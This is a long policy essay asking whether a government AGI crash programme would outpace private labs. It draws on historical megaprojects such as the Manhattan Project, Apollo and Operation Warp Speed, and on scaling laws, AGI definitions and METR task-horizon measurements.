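A single project would give up the benefits of competition. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that markets are a way of discovering which ideas work. Under state control, officials would have to decide which companies to support and which technical solutions to develop. If they chose badly, there might be no rival left to show them a better approach.

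That danger is greatest when nobody knows how to build AGI. If LeCun or Marcus is right, the most useful work may be going on in a small company that officials would never have chosen. On the runway, where the main ideas are in place, there is less left to discover and competition is less valuable. Thierer's objection is therefore weakest in the situation Levin and Maas have in mind. It still applies to some extent, because a sprint would have many engineering problems left that rival teams might solve in different ways.

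Thierer also objects to partial public ownership, such as Senator Sanders's proposal that the government own half of each large AI company. But public ownership may not delay research if the government only collects dividends and leaves the research alone. Merging the laboratories disrupts them even if the government owns no shares.

A merger would depend on the people who know how to train the models, and any who disliked the new conditions could resign and join a company abroad. It's hard to say how many would, but if there are only a few hundred core researchers, even modest losses could matter. Public purchasing also tends to be slow because the rules against favouritism involve tenders and appeals, though Congress could waive some of them in an emergency.

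Levin and Maas mention an alternative, secret subsidies to private companies, which would avoid much of this disruption. Researchers would stay where they were, and companies would keep buying equipment as usual. But chips and secrets would remain divided between rivals, and pooling them is most of what the government could usefully contribute in 2026.

Safety rules could add further delays. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to centralise, but she recommends that any such project have a board with the power to block new training runs, and formal checkpoints before each stage of development. She also wants the project to report on its models whenever effective compute rises by a certain amount. Under their rules when she wrote, OpenAI was to test its models at every doubling and Anthropic at every fourfold increase. Over a hundredfold increase, a project would reach six doublings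 but only three fourfold steps. If work stopped for a month each time, testing at every doubling would add three more months of delay than testing at every fourfold increase. That delay may be worth accepting to avoid a disaster, but it would reduce the time saved.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares a US national project with the present light-touch approach. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and favour an international halt to the most advanced AI development. They judge that a national project would lower the risk of misuse from high to low, because fewer people could get hold of powerful models, but would raise the risks of war and of a lasting authoritarian regime from medium to high. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high under either approach.

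These ratings concern safety, but war would also affect speed. Berg and Ho warn that a conflict over Taiwan could prevent Nvidia from supplying chips for the project they describe. A government that started a project because it feared such a war could lose its chip supply if the war came.

Barnett and Scher also doubt that the present approach can last, because they expect governments to intervene more as AI becomes important to their economies and armed forces. If so, the companies' progress would partly reflect government involvement even without a national project. Governments might relieve shortages and improve security while leaving the laboratories in competition, in which case fully merging them would save less time.

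Governments have rarely taken over the industries that supply their armies with electricity, steel and jet engines. They buy what they need and keep the last few steps secret, such as the design of a particular aircraft. If AGI turns out to be a general input like electricity, a government could buy it from companies and combine it with its own secret data and tools. This would work less well if a finished model needed little adaptation to become a weapon, because a thief who copied the weights would have nearly everything needed to make one. The government would then have a strong reason to guard the model or even take control of it, but that would be no reason to expect the state to build it sooner than companies would.

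## What earlier crash programmes show

Anyone who expects a state to reach AGI sooner than companies would relies on the record of earlier crash programmes, above all the Manhattan Project. Levin and Maas treat that project as a model of what money can do once a theory is mature. If they are right, spending should have achieved little while physicists were still settling the main ideas, and a great deal afterwards.

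### From fission to the first test

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus by a neutron. Enrico Fermi's team had caused fission in 1934 without realising it, and physicists and chemists worldwide missed the explanation for four years, as Ord recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). Within about a week of the news, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each saw that fission might start a chain reaction, in which every split nucleus releases neutrons that split others.

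In early 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Britain, wrote a secret memorandum arguing that a bomb would need surprisingly little uranium-235. Britain's MAUD Committee developed their calculations and reported in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. The American uranium committee ignored the report until Mark Oliphant, an Australian in the British programme, flew to the United States and persuaded influential physicists there to press for action.

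The Army took charge in 1942 and in September appointed General Leslie Groves to lead the project. On 2 December Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first nuclear reactor. The first bomb test, Trinity, took place on 16 July 1945.

Spending rose soon after the theory was worked out. By Ord's count, the American government spent $15 million on the bomb in the three years before Groves's appointment and more than a hundred times as much in the three years after it. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes in *The Manhattan Project* that the Army spent an average of $2.5 million a day in 1944, or $15 million every six days.

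That sequence fits the argument, but it doesn't prove that large sums would have been useless before 1942, because nobody spent them. Part of the early delay came from bad management. Popp and Reed, who studied what Germany could have built with its wartime resources, conclude that a few plutonium bombs might have been possible if Germany had started a coordinated, aggressive project by about mid-1940. German scientists didn't work out that plutonium could fuel a bomb until that July, and they never found any. The German government would therefore have had to commit to the project when plutonium had only been predicted.

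### What was still unknown in 1942

When Roosevelt gave his final approval in December 1942, American scientists knew that a bomb needed fast neutrons, that uranium-235 and plutonium could both fuel one, and that a reactor could produce plutonium. They did not know which method of enriching uranium would work on an industrial scale, exactly how much fuel a bomb needed, or that the simplest design would fail with plutonium. Martin and Halina are right that the project rested on well-understood principles, but *Do We Want Another Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2012) calls it a huge gamble at long odds, a fact people now overlook because the project succeeded.

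Some of the theory was also wrong. Frisch and Peierls thought about a kilogram of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb, and the MAUD report raised that to about 11 kilograms. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium. Wellerstein notes that German scientists made more accurate predictions. American officials had thought a bomb too difficult to be worth the effort, but the optimistic British figures changed their minds, so the error helped to start the Manhattan Project.

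German officials reviewed their uranium work in early 1942 and decided against a large programme. Wellerstein says they judged a bomb feasible but too slow, risky and expensive for a war they expected to win soon. Popp and Reed think the German scientists never understood the workings of a bomb as well as Frisch and Peierls did, and that nobody asked them for an analysis on which the government could base a decision. If Wellerstein is right, two governments with roughly similar knowledge made opposite choices because one was more willing to spend. Popp and Reed's account would mean that Germany also lacked part of the theory, which supports Levin and Maas more directly.

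### Four ways to enrich uranium

Uranium-235 is chemically identical to the far more common uranium-238, so engineers had to separate the two by a tiny difference in mass. By the end of 1942 they had four main candidate methods. They could bend streams of charged uranium atoms with magnets, force uranium gas through a porous barrier, heat one side of a column of uranium and cool the other, or spin the gas in a centrifuge.

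Nobody could tell which method of enriching uranium would work best at full scale, so the project built enormous plants for the magnetic and barrier methods at the same time, using about half of its budget. Project leaders had generally intended the methods as rivals, much as in Scherer's calculation of parallel research, but late in the war engineers found that having several was useful because each suited a different stage. Heated columns, a third method, raised the proportion of uranium-235 from 0.72% to 0.86%, porous barriers then raised it to 23%, and magnets raised it to an average of 84%.

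The Manhattan Project had practically abandoned centrifuges by 1944. After the war, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States made them work with fairly minor changes that used existing engineering techniques, and the centrifuges were about 50 times more efficient than the other methods. Ord thinks the wartime teams settled on a basic design too quickly and then only adjusted its details. A commenter on the forum post *Manhattan project for aligned AI* repeats a novelist's estimate that centrifuges would have produced a bomb a year earlier. That is only a guess, but the project clearly missed the best method despite a nearly unlimited budget.

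### The plutonium surprise

Los Alamos had planned to use a gun-type design for both uranium and plutonium. An explosive charge would fire one piece of fuel along a barrel into another, making a mass large enough to explode. In spring 1944 scientists there tested the first reactor-made plutonium and found that it contained too much plutonium-240, which gives off stray neutrons. These would start the chain reaction before the pieces had come together, so the bomb would fizzle. Removing the plutonium-240 was practically impossible.

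In July the laboratory gave up the plutonium gun and turned to implosion, in which shaped explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. It tested such a bomb a year later, at Trinity. According to Ord, the project finished its first uranium bomb and its first plutonium bomb within three days of each other.

The Manhattan Project recovered from a serious scientific surprise in its second year, partly because someone had already suggested implosion and work on the uranium bomb could continue regardless. Even so, Ord doubts that implosion would have been ready in time without John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky. Los Alamos accounted for only 4% of the project's costs, so it was short of experts like them rather than money. Until nearly the end, the bomb needed both what Ord calls "insight", which depends on a few highly talented people, and "grind", which money and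 ordinary labour can supply.

He adds that if the Americans had foreseen the plutonium problem, they might well have abandoned plutonium, although it eventually gave them more bombs than uranium did at about a third of the cost. Along with the mistaken British estimates, this suggests that a better theory might have discouraged the project. A government that waits until scientists have identified every difficulty may start too late or not at all.

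### How much time the project saved

The Manhattan Project's leaders kept fairly close to their schedule, at great expense. In June 1942 they expected weapons by 1944, and in December they expected six by the first half of 1945. They had three by the summer of 1945, at about five times their cost estimate. Windows on Theory's *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023) observes that they always chose saving time over saving money.

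Historians are more willing to say that this brought the bomb forward than to say by how much. Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, thinks the United States would probably not have had a bomb by the summer of 1945 if American officials had kept to their view of early 1941, before the British intervened. He says no country has produced its first nuclear weapon faster than the project did, in three years.

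Later bomb programmes give a rough idea of how much time the American crash effort saved. Britain decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and tested one in October 1952, five and three-quarter years later. China took about nine and three-quarter years, from January 1955 to October 1964. The American project took two years and ten months from Groves's appointment to Trinity, which suggests a saving of roughly three to seven years. Knowing that a bomb was possible should have sped up the British and Chinese programmes, though their much smaller economies should have slowed them. In peacetime an American government might also have started much later than 1942.

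Windows on Theory argues that the cost of a new technology falls exponentially over time, and points out that many countries could later build a bomb, or come close, for much less. If the cost halves every h years, a country with a tenth of the budget has to wait about 3.3 × h years longer, because it takes about 3.3 halvings to reduce a cost to a tenth. With an illustrative halving time of two years, a country willing to spend $200 million instead of $2 billion would have had its bomb between six and seven years later. Some of the fall in cost came from what the Americans revealed, so the bomb would have become cheaper more slowly if nobody had built one.

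### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union had a successful project to copy. Its scientists had wrongly concluded that a reactor needed enriched uranium, because they had considered only uniform mixtures of uranium and the material that slows the neutrons. In 1943 spies reported that the Americans and British were working on reactors with natural uranium. Soviet scientists then considered other arrangements and almost immediately found the right one, lumps of uranium in a regular lattice. Spies also told them about plutonium bombs.

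The Soviet government expanded its programme immediately after Hiroshima and tested a plutonium bomb in August 1949. Ord compares the decision to fund a bomb project before Hiroshima to an auction in which every bidder pays but only a high enough bid wins anything. A government that thinks a project has a 25% chance of success can justify it only if success is worth more than four times the cost. Once a rival has succeeded, the result needs to be worth only a little more than the cost.

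But the Soviet Union's final push took four years, longer than the whole Manhattan Project. One reason was a shortage of uranium, and the supplies it seized in Germany brought forward its first plutonium-producing reactor by about a year. Proof that a bomb was possible could replace some of the theory, but the country still needed mines and factories. A country that learned that a rival had built AGI would have a similar reason to spend heavily, but it would only be the second to build it.

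### Sorting out the costs

Sources give different total costs for the bomb mainly because they stop counting at different times. Ord's $1.83 billion covers spending to the end of August 1945, including the Air Force's modified bombers and crew training, while Stine's $2.2 billion covers spending through 1946. Stine puts peak spending in 1946 and Ord puts it in 1944. Ord's date is more plausible because Wellerstein's monthly figures for both staff and spending peak around then. Ord calculates that the whole bomb programme cost as much as nine days of American war spending.

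Apollo received $3.0 billion in the 1966 fiscal year by Stine's figures, or 0.4% of GDP. The higher estimate of 0.8% covers all of NASA. Stine puts NASA's total funding at $4.5 billion, or about 0.6% of GDP, but federal budget tables show that the agency spent about $5.9 billion that year, or nearly 0.8%. The 0.4% figure is the fairer comparison with the Manhattan Project, whose costs exclude other wartime research.

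### The Moon, the genome and the vaccines

Fabius Maximus' *Could a new “Manhattan Project” produce radically new energy sources?* (2010) expresses the common view that Apollo was an engineering project whose science was already well developed. This is mostly right. The laws of motion needed to reach the Moon were nearly 300 years old. But when President Kennedy proposed the landing in May 1961, the United States had only 15 minutes' experience of human spaceflight, and no country had joined two spacecraft in orbit.

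Engineers also solved some problems before there was an adequate theory. The main engines of the Saturn V rocket had violent pressure waves that nobody could predict reliably. Engineers set off small explosives inside running engines to trigger these waves, and changed the design until the waves died down by themselves. They could do this because each test gave a quick, clear result.

Apollo cost $19.4 billion over 14 fiscal years. Its haste contributed to a fire that killed three astronauts during a rehearsal in January 1967, and NASA did not launch another crew for more than 20 months. Even so, the programme probably brought the first Moon landing forward by decades, as nobody has landed there since December 1972. A state could expect to save much less time where companies are already pursuing the same goal.

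The Human Genome Project started in 1990 with a method of reading DNA that Frederick Sanger had published in 1977. Biologists understood the method but needed to make it much faster and cheaper. They finished in 2003, two years ahead of plan, although about 8% of the genome remained unread until 2022. The project accelerated after a private company, Celera, announced in 1998 that it would finish first, so competition may have saved as much time as public money did.

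Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid vaccines, is a better example of spending money to save time. Researchers already knew from related viruses which protein to target, and they had several ways of making a vaccine. From May 2020 the government backed six vaccines of three types and paid manufacturers to produce doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. It spent between $10 billion and $20 billion in the programme's first year, less than 0.1% of GDP. Regulators authorised the first vaccine that December, about 11 months after scientists had published the virus's genetic sequence. The fastest earlier vaccine, for mumps, had taken about four years.

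Even in Operation Warp Speed, money could not shorten every step. The trials had to wait until enough volunteers had caught Covid-19, and regulators wanted about two months of safety data after the last dose. It is also unclear how much of the speed was due to the government. The first authorised vaccine came from Pfizer and BioNTech, which had accepted a large advance order from Warp Speed but none of its development funding.

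### Programmes that fell short

The Pentagon agency DARPA spent about $100 million a year on its Strategic Computing Initiative from 1983 to 1993. Levin and Maas, who rely on a history by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, say the initiative was pursuing what is now called AGI with a very primitive understanding of what that would entail. The planners expected faster chips and parallel computers to support more intelligent programs, which would run a self-driving military vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles. The initiative never produced machines with general intelligence, but it helped to establish parallel computing. Planning software that DARPA funded in the same period helped the American military move people and equipment for the 1991 Gulf War.

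Fear of Japan had helped DARPA get the money. In 1982 the Japanese government began its Fifth Generation project, which spent about $400 million over ten years on computers designed to reason by formal logic. The project produced working parallel machines and trained many researchers. But ordinary computers improved so quickly that few customers wanted specialised ones, and the project never achieved the fluent conversation and translation its planners had hoped for.

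Both programmes relied mainly on rules and logic and gave much less attention to the neural networks behind today's AI systems. But neither is good evidence about spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Strategic Computing took about 0.002% of American GDP in the late 1980s, roughly one two-hundredth of the Manhattan Project's peak share.

The "War on Cancer" began in December 1971, when President Nixon signed a law authorising about $1.6 billion over three years. Biologists did not yet know that damage to normal genes can cause cancer, and important evidence came only in 1976. In *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013), Wellerstein points out that the campaign did not end cancer and revealed a far bigger problem than many people had realised. He adds that it may be unfair to call it a failure, since doctors can now treat many cancers and researchers have learned a great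 deal. The American death rate from cancer has fallen by about a third since 1991, partly because fewer people smoke. Public money helped to build the missing theory, but this took decades.

After the oil shocks of the 1970s, American energy research received as much money as Apollo's annual average, about $7 billion a year in 2008 dollars from 1975 to 1980. Stine attributes the disappointing results partly to the programme's goals. The government wanted varied, clean and commercially viable energy sources, and these aims sometimes conflicted. It was also developing technology for private customers, who could refuse to buy it, whereas the government was the customer for the bomb and the Moon rocket. A military AGI project would find a customer more easily, but might find it just as hard to agree on a goal.

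Fusion energy is the strongest evidence that a mature theory is not enough. By the late 1930s physicists knew that fusing light nuclei powers the stars, and in 1952 the United States set off a fusion bomb. But nobody has yet built a fusion power station, because it is very difficult to keep the hot fuel stable for long enough. Levin and Maas put the projected cost of ITER, the largest fusion experiment, at just under $2 billion a year for 12 years of construction. In 2024 ITER's managers postponed the start of research to 2034.

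A lack of money may also have delayed fusion. In 1976 American planners estimated that the largest useful effort could produce a demonstration power station by about 1990, while funding at roughly the existing level would never produce one. Congress never funded the faster options, so nobody knows whether the planners were right or as mistaken as those of Strategic Computing.

### What the table can bear

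| Programme | Theory at the start | Clear test of success | Resources | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–45 | Principles known; best enrichment method and plutonium design unknown | Yes: a nuclear explosion | About $2 billion; 0.4% of GDP at peak | Two types of bomb in three years |
| Soviet bomb, 1943–49 | Proof from 1945 that a bomb works, plus stolen information | Yes: a nuclear explosion | Large, but uncertain | Test four years after Hiroshima |
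| Apollo, 1961–72 | Physics known; docking and engine stability unsolved | Yes: land people and return them | $19.4 billion; 0.4% of GDP at peak | Landing in eight years |
| Human Genome Project, 1990–2003 | Method known but slow | Yes: a complete sequence | About $400 million a year in 2020 dollars | About 92% of the genome in 13 years |
| Operation Warp Speed, from 2020 | Target and several methods known; effectiveness unknown | Yes: clinical trials | $10–20 billion in the first year | First vaccine in seven months |
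| Strategic Computing, 1983–93 | No theory of general intelligence | Only for the demonstrations | About $100 million a year | No general intelligence; better computers and planning software |
| Fifth Generation, 1982–92 | Logic programming known; no sign that it would lead to human-like reasoning | No | About $400 million | Working machines with few users |
| War on Cancer, from 1971 | Causes mostly unknown | No | About $1.6 billion authorised for three years | No general cure; better treatments |
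| US energy research, 1975–80 | Varied by technology | No: conflicting goals | $40 billion in 2008 dollars; 0.1% of GDP at peak | No substitute for oil |
| Fusion power, from the 1950s | Energy source understood; control of hot fuel was not | Yes: net power from a working plant | ITER alone: nearly $2 billion a year | No power station |

If the first five programmes count as having a mature theory and the other five do not, the programmes with a mature theory are exactly the ones that succeeded. If maturity had nothing to do with success, the chance of such a perfect match would be one in 252.

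That result depends on judgements of maturity made by someone who already knows how each programme ended. A sceptic could say that the bomb's theory was immature, since its fuel estimates were wrong and its plutonium design failed, and that the theory of fusion was mature. Four of the five mature cases and one of the five immature ones would then be successes, and the probability of getting at least that good a match by chance would rise to about one in ten. Even that figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the ten cases are not a random sample.

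Having a clear test of success matches the outcomes almost as well as having a good theory, with fusion as the only exception. This is partly because people can agree that a programme succeeded only if they know what it was meant to achieve. Los Alamos could announce success after the Trinity test, but cancer research had no single test that could show cancer had been beaten. We therefore cannot tell from the table how much a good theory helped and how much a well-defined goal did.

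The programmes also differ in how much they spent. Only the Manhattan Project and Apollo are known to have reached 0.4% of GDP, and both began with a good deal of theory. No programme in the table spent that much without a theory, probably because governments rarely approve it. The failures therefore cannot show that a budget that large would have been wasted, though they give no reason to expect that it would have worked.

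Famous successes also attract more attention. Wellerstein set a Google news alert for the phrase "Manhattan Project" and found that almost every day someone was calling for a new one, while hardly anyone calls for a new Strategic Computing Initiative. McGowan (2019), in *Was the Manhattan Project a Fluke?*, goes further and argues that the original was a fluke with many failed imitators. That is too strong if it means the project succeeded by luck alone, because it pursued several routes to a bomb at once to guard against bad luck.

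The same bias affects the five precedents that Levin and Maas cite for large-scale engineering. The list omits ITER, though they mention it when comparing costs, and Strategic Computing appears only in a footnote. The list also omits the Superconducting Super Collider, an American particle accelerator that Congress cancelled in 1993 after its cost had risen to $12 billion, as Martin and Halina note. Its theory was about as mature as the Large Hadron Collider's, but it lost political support.

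Of the five precedents, only the Manhattan Project and Apollo show a government paying heavily to finish within the eight years that Levin and Maas allow for a sprint. LIGO took 19 years, the Human Genome Project 13 and the Large Hadron Collider about ten. These three show that large teams can finish difficult work when they know what to build, but not that spending more can speed up the work.

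## How well theorised AGI is today

"Well theorised" can mean that scientists can explain why something happens, or that they have a reliable rule for how much of it a given effort will produce. The Manhattan Project had both kinds of theory. Physicists could explain the chain reaction and estimate how much uranium a bomb needed and how fast a plant would produce it. Some of their estimates were badly wrong, but engineers could still plan with them.

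Levin and Maas want AGI research to provide both some explanation of general intelligence and some reliable rules. Researchers need something like an explanation to list the sub-problems, because they have to know what the parts are. A production function, which relates inputs to output, requires only a reliable rule. In 2020, Levin and Maas wrote that people could say what an AGI would do, but not which mechanisms produce general intelligence in the brain.

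Judging by earlier programmes, a sprint depends more on having a rule than on being able to explain it. Apollo's engineers fixed the Saturn V's pressure waves without an adequate theory, while fusion researchers have a good theory and still no power station. An explanation matters most when engineers go beyond anything they have tested. People used Hooke's law, that a spring stretches in proportion to its load, long before they could explain it in terms of atoms. But every spring has a load beyond which it stays bent, and engineers have to ruin a few springs to find it. Nobody can test a rule for AGI this way, because there is no AGI to check it against.

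### Breaking AGI into abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. This is a somewhat easier standard than "every cognitive domain", since even well-educated adults are bad at some things. They test ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. Each ability is worth ten points, and a score of 100 means AGI.

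| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Three of the ten abilities did not improve at all as OpenAI's models gained 30 points in 29 months, so the trend in the total is an unreliable guide to future progress. At that rate the models would gain the other 43 points by early 2029, but the total cannot pass 90 if memory storage stays at zero. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90 points and no memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the separate scores as well as the total.

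Halina and Martin complained in 2019 that nobody agreed on how to recognise AGI, but there is more agreement now. Gary Marcus, who thinks current systems lack something basic, and Eric Schmidt, who has warned of a race to superintelligence, both helped write this definition. The group has agreed on a test for AGI but not on how to build a system that would pass it.

Google DeepMind's list, in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), divides cognition into ten faculties. Memory, reasoning and perception appear on both lists, but DeepMind's also includes metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking) and has no separate entry for mathematics or speed. Testers would give the same tasks to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and report the share of people the system beats on each faculty. They cannot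 do this properly yet because good tests are scarce for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

The two groups would also judge the same system differently. Many systems make up for a lack of lasting memory by rereading large amounts of text each time or by searching a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they hide a missing ability. Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind would test the whole system with its built-in tools, because outsiders often cannot separate the model from the rest. If a state project built a system with excellent search but no lasting memory, it might be close to its goal by Burnell's standard and well short of it by Hendrycks's.

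*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of rival definitions, notes that definitions based on human psychological tests leave out the ability to act independently and do not specify whether performing well when prompted is enough. A system could perhaps score 100 points and still do nothing until it received instructions.

### Abilities to reach or problems to solve

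These are lists of abilities to reach, while Levin and Maas ask for a list of sub-problems to solve. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because a sub-problem can also be stated as a goal. Separating uranium-235 from uranium-238 was one such goal, and nobody knew at first which method would work best. It was a useful sub-problem because physicists knew that enough separated uranium would explode, and could estimate how much each method would produce before anyone built a plant.

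Neither list of abilities offers that assurance. Both groups stress that the abilities overlap and depend on one another, so ten separate successes might not produce a general system. Burnell and colleagues call it a hypothesis that their ten faculties are the important ones. They deliberately describe what a system can do, not how it does it, so that their framework doesn't favour any method of building one.

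Hendrycks and colleagues come closer to naming problems in a short passage on barriers to AGI, which lists hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact), continual learning, spatial memory, an intuitive grasp of physics and abstract reasoning. For memory, they suggest a possible mechanism, a small add-on module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as the model gains experience. A government could pay ten teams to build such modules at once, but nobody can calculate beforehand how well one would work or whether a model with one would be general.

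In autumn 2025 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted that the company would have AI able to do research at the level of an intern by September 2026, and more advanced research by March 2028, according to The Information. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached the intern-level goal on time. The paper defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

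OpenAI named a target a year ahead and then hit it, so it seems to have some ability to predict its own progress. This evidence is weaker because OpenAI chose both the target and how to measure it. "Intern" and "researcher" are job descriptions, and an engineer could not work out from either one what to build next. OpenAI also admits that it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.

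### What a scaling law predicts

The nearest thing to a production function is a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data and training compute. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a widely used one in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

- L is the model's average error when it predicts the next token. For each token, the error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer.
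- N is the number of parameters, so A/Nᵃ is the error that comes from the model being too small.
- D is the number of tokens in the training data, so B/Dᵇ is the error that comes from having too little data.
- E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next.
- A, B, a and b are constants that researchers estimate, along with E, from many smaller training runs.

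DeepMind estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Its Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula gives an error of 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163, or about 1.94. A model with that error typically gives the right token a probability of about 14%. Ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data would take roughly 100 times as much compute, and would cut the error to 1.81 and raise the probability to about 16%. No amount of compute could raise it above about 18%.

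A government could use such a formula to divide its budget, but it would have to choose the right one. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that a developer with ten times as much compute should make its model 5.5 times bigger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that model size and data should grow about equally. Their Chinchilla model performed better than DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used about the same amount of compute, but was a quarter of the size and trained on more than four times as much data. A crash programme that relied on the best scaling law available in 2021 would have wasted a good deal of its computing power.

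Even the newer constants are uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI refitted DeepMind's formula in 2024 and put E at 1.82, which would lower the ceiling from 18% to 16%. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that nobody knows why error falls along a regular curve. Researchers have proposed several explanations, most based on patterns in the data, but no theory can reliably predict a and b before anyone runs the experiments. The laws also apply only within one family of network designs, so a new design needs new measurements.

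### Why error is not ability

A formula for a model's error does not predict its abilities, partly because the error is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose only one token in a thousand depends on a certain kind of reasoning. If the model's error on those tokens falls from 5 to 1, the probability it gives to the right answer rises from under 1% to 37%. The model has gone from very poor to fairly good at that reasoning, but its average error has fallen by only 0.004.

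A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish a 50-step task about once in 200 attempts. At 99% per step, it will succeed in about 60% of attempts. Steady improvement on single steps can therefore look like the sudden arrival of a new ability on long tasks. Post-training and the software around a model also change what it can do, and the formula covers neither.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, is fairly optimistic about forecasting despite this. It finds that once scaling starts to produce real progress on a task, performance tends to keep improving predictably. But this pattern can't be used to forecast progress on tasks where models have made none so far. Epoch AI says it is unclear how much more scaling AGI would take, or whether AGI also needs significant new algorithms.

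Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, show how hard such advances are to predict. Earlier systems could already spend more computing power on a question, but reinforcement learning (training that rewards correct answers) made the extra computing far more useful. Epoch AI counts this partly in favour of scaling, because many researchers had expected something like it and it worked only once models were large enough. But Epoch also accepts that nobody could have predicted the advance from earlier results.

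### How long a task a model can finish

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures ability more directly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, that the model is predicted to complete at a given success rate. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains how METR arrives at it. METR runs each model about eight times on each task, times people on the same tasks, and then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. One can write the curve as

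p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls on longer tasks. If k is 1 and the 50% horizon is 16 hours, the model succeeds at 80% of four-hour tasks. If someone needs it to be right 98% of the time, they can trust it only with tasks of about 20 minutes. A horizon of a week would not mean that anyone could safely leave the model alone for a week.

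In January 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. It later found an error that had raised its estimates for recent models by up to about a fifth. In May, it estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above that level. When a model completes nearly every task, the results show little about where it would start to fail.

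METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. That would be a tenfold increase each year. These figures are second-hand, and the human times for the longest tasks are estimates, so they deserve less trust than the earlier figures.

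The results in the same update depended heavily on the task. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of programming problems because a computer can check the answers. Good judgement about which research question to pursue is much harder to reward, since the result may not be clear for months.

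*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, argues that this makes METR's chart misleading. Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google on their own employees' work with AI, which is messier than benchmark tasks, and finds much shorter horizons. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly than METR's trend between June and October 2026. Four months is a short period, and Naam has no comparable data from Anthropic, but his finding fits OpenAI's own report that people often have to step in.

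### A trend over time is not a production function

METR's chart plots AI ability against dates, but a government needs to know how ability depends on spending. The chart is an unreliable guide to that when something other than spending also changes over time.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports on a METR review of Anthropic's internal data. The review found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast on an index of benchmarks since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was sure that faster growth in computing power was not the reason. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though with a lot of uncertainty. If the 1.9 estimate is right, someone relying on the earlier trend would have predicted only about half of the following year's progress.

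Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR also cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, finds the acceleration convincing, but concedes that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could see a single jump, at Mythos, and no change in the underlying rate.

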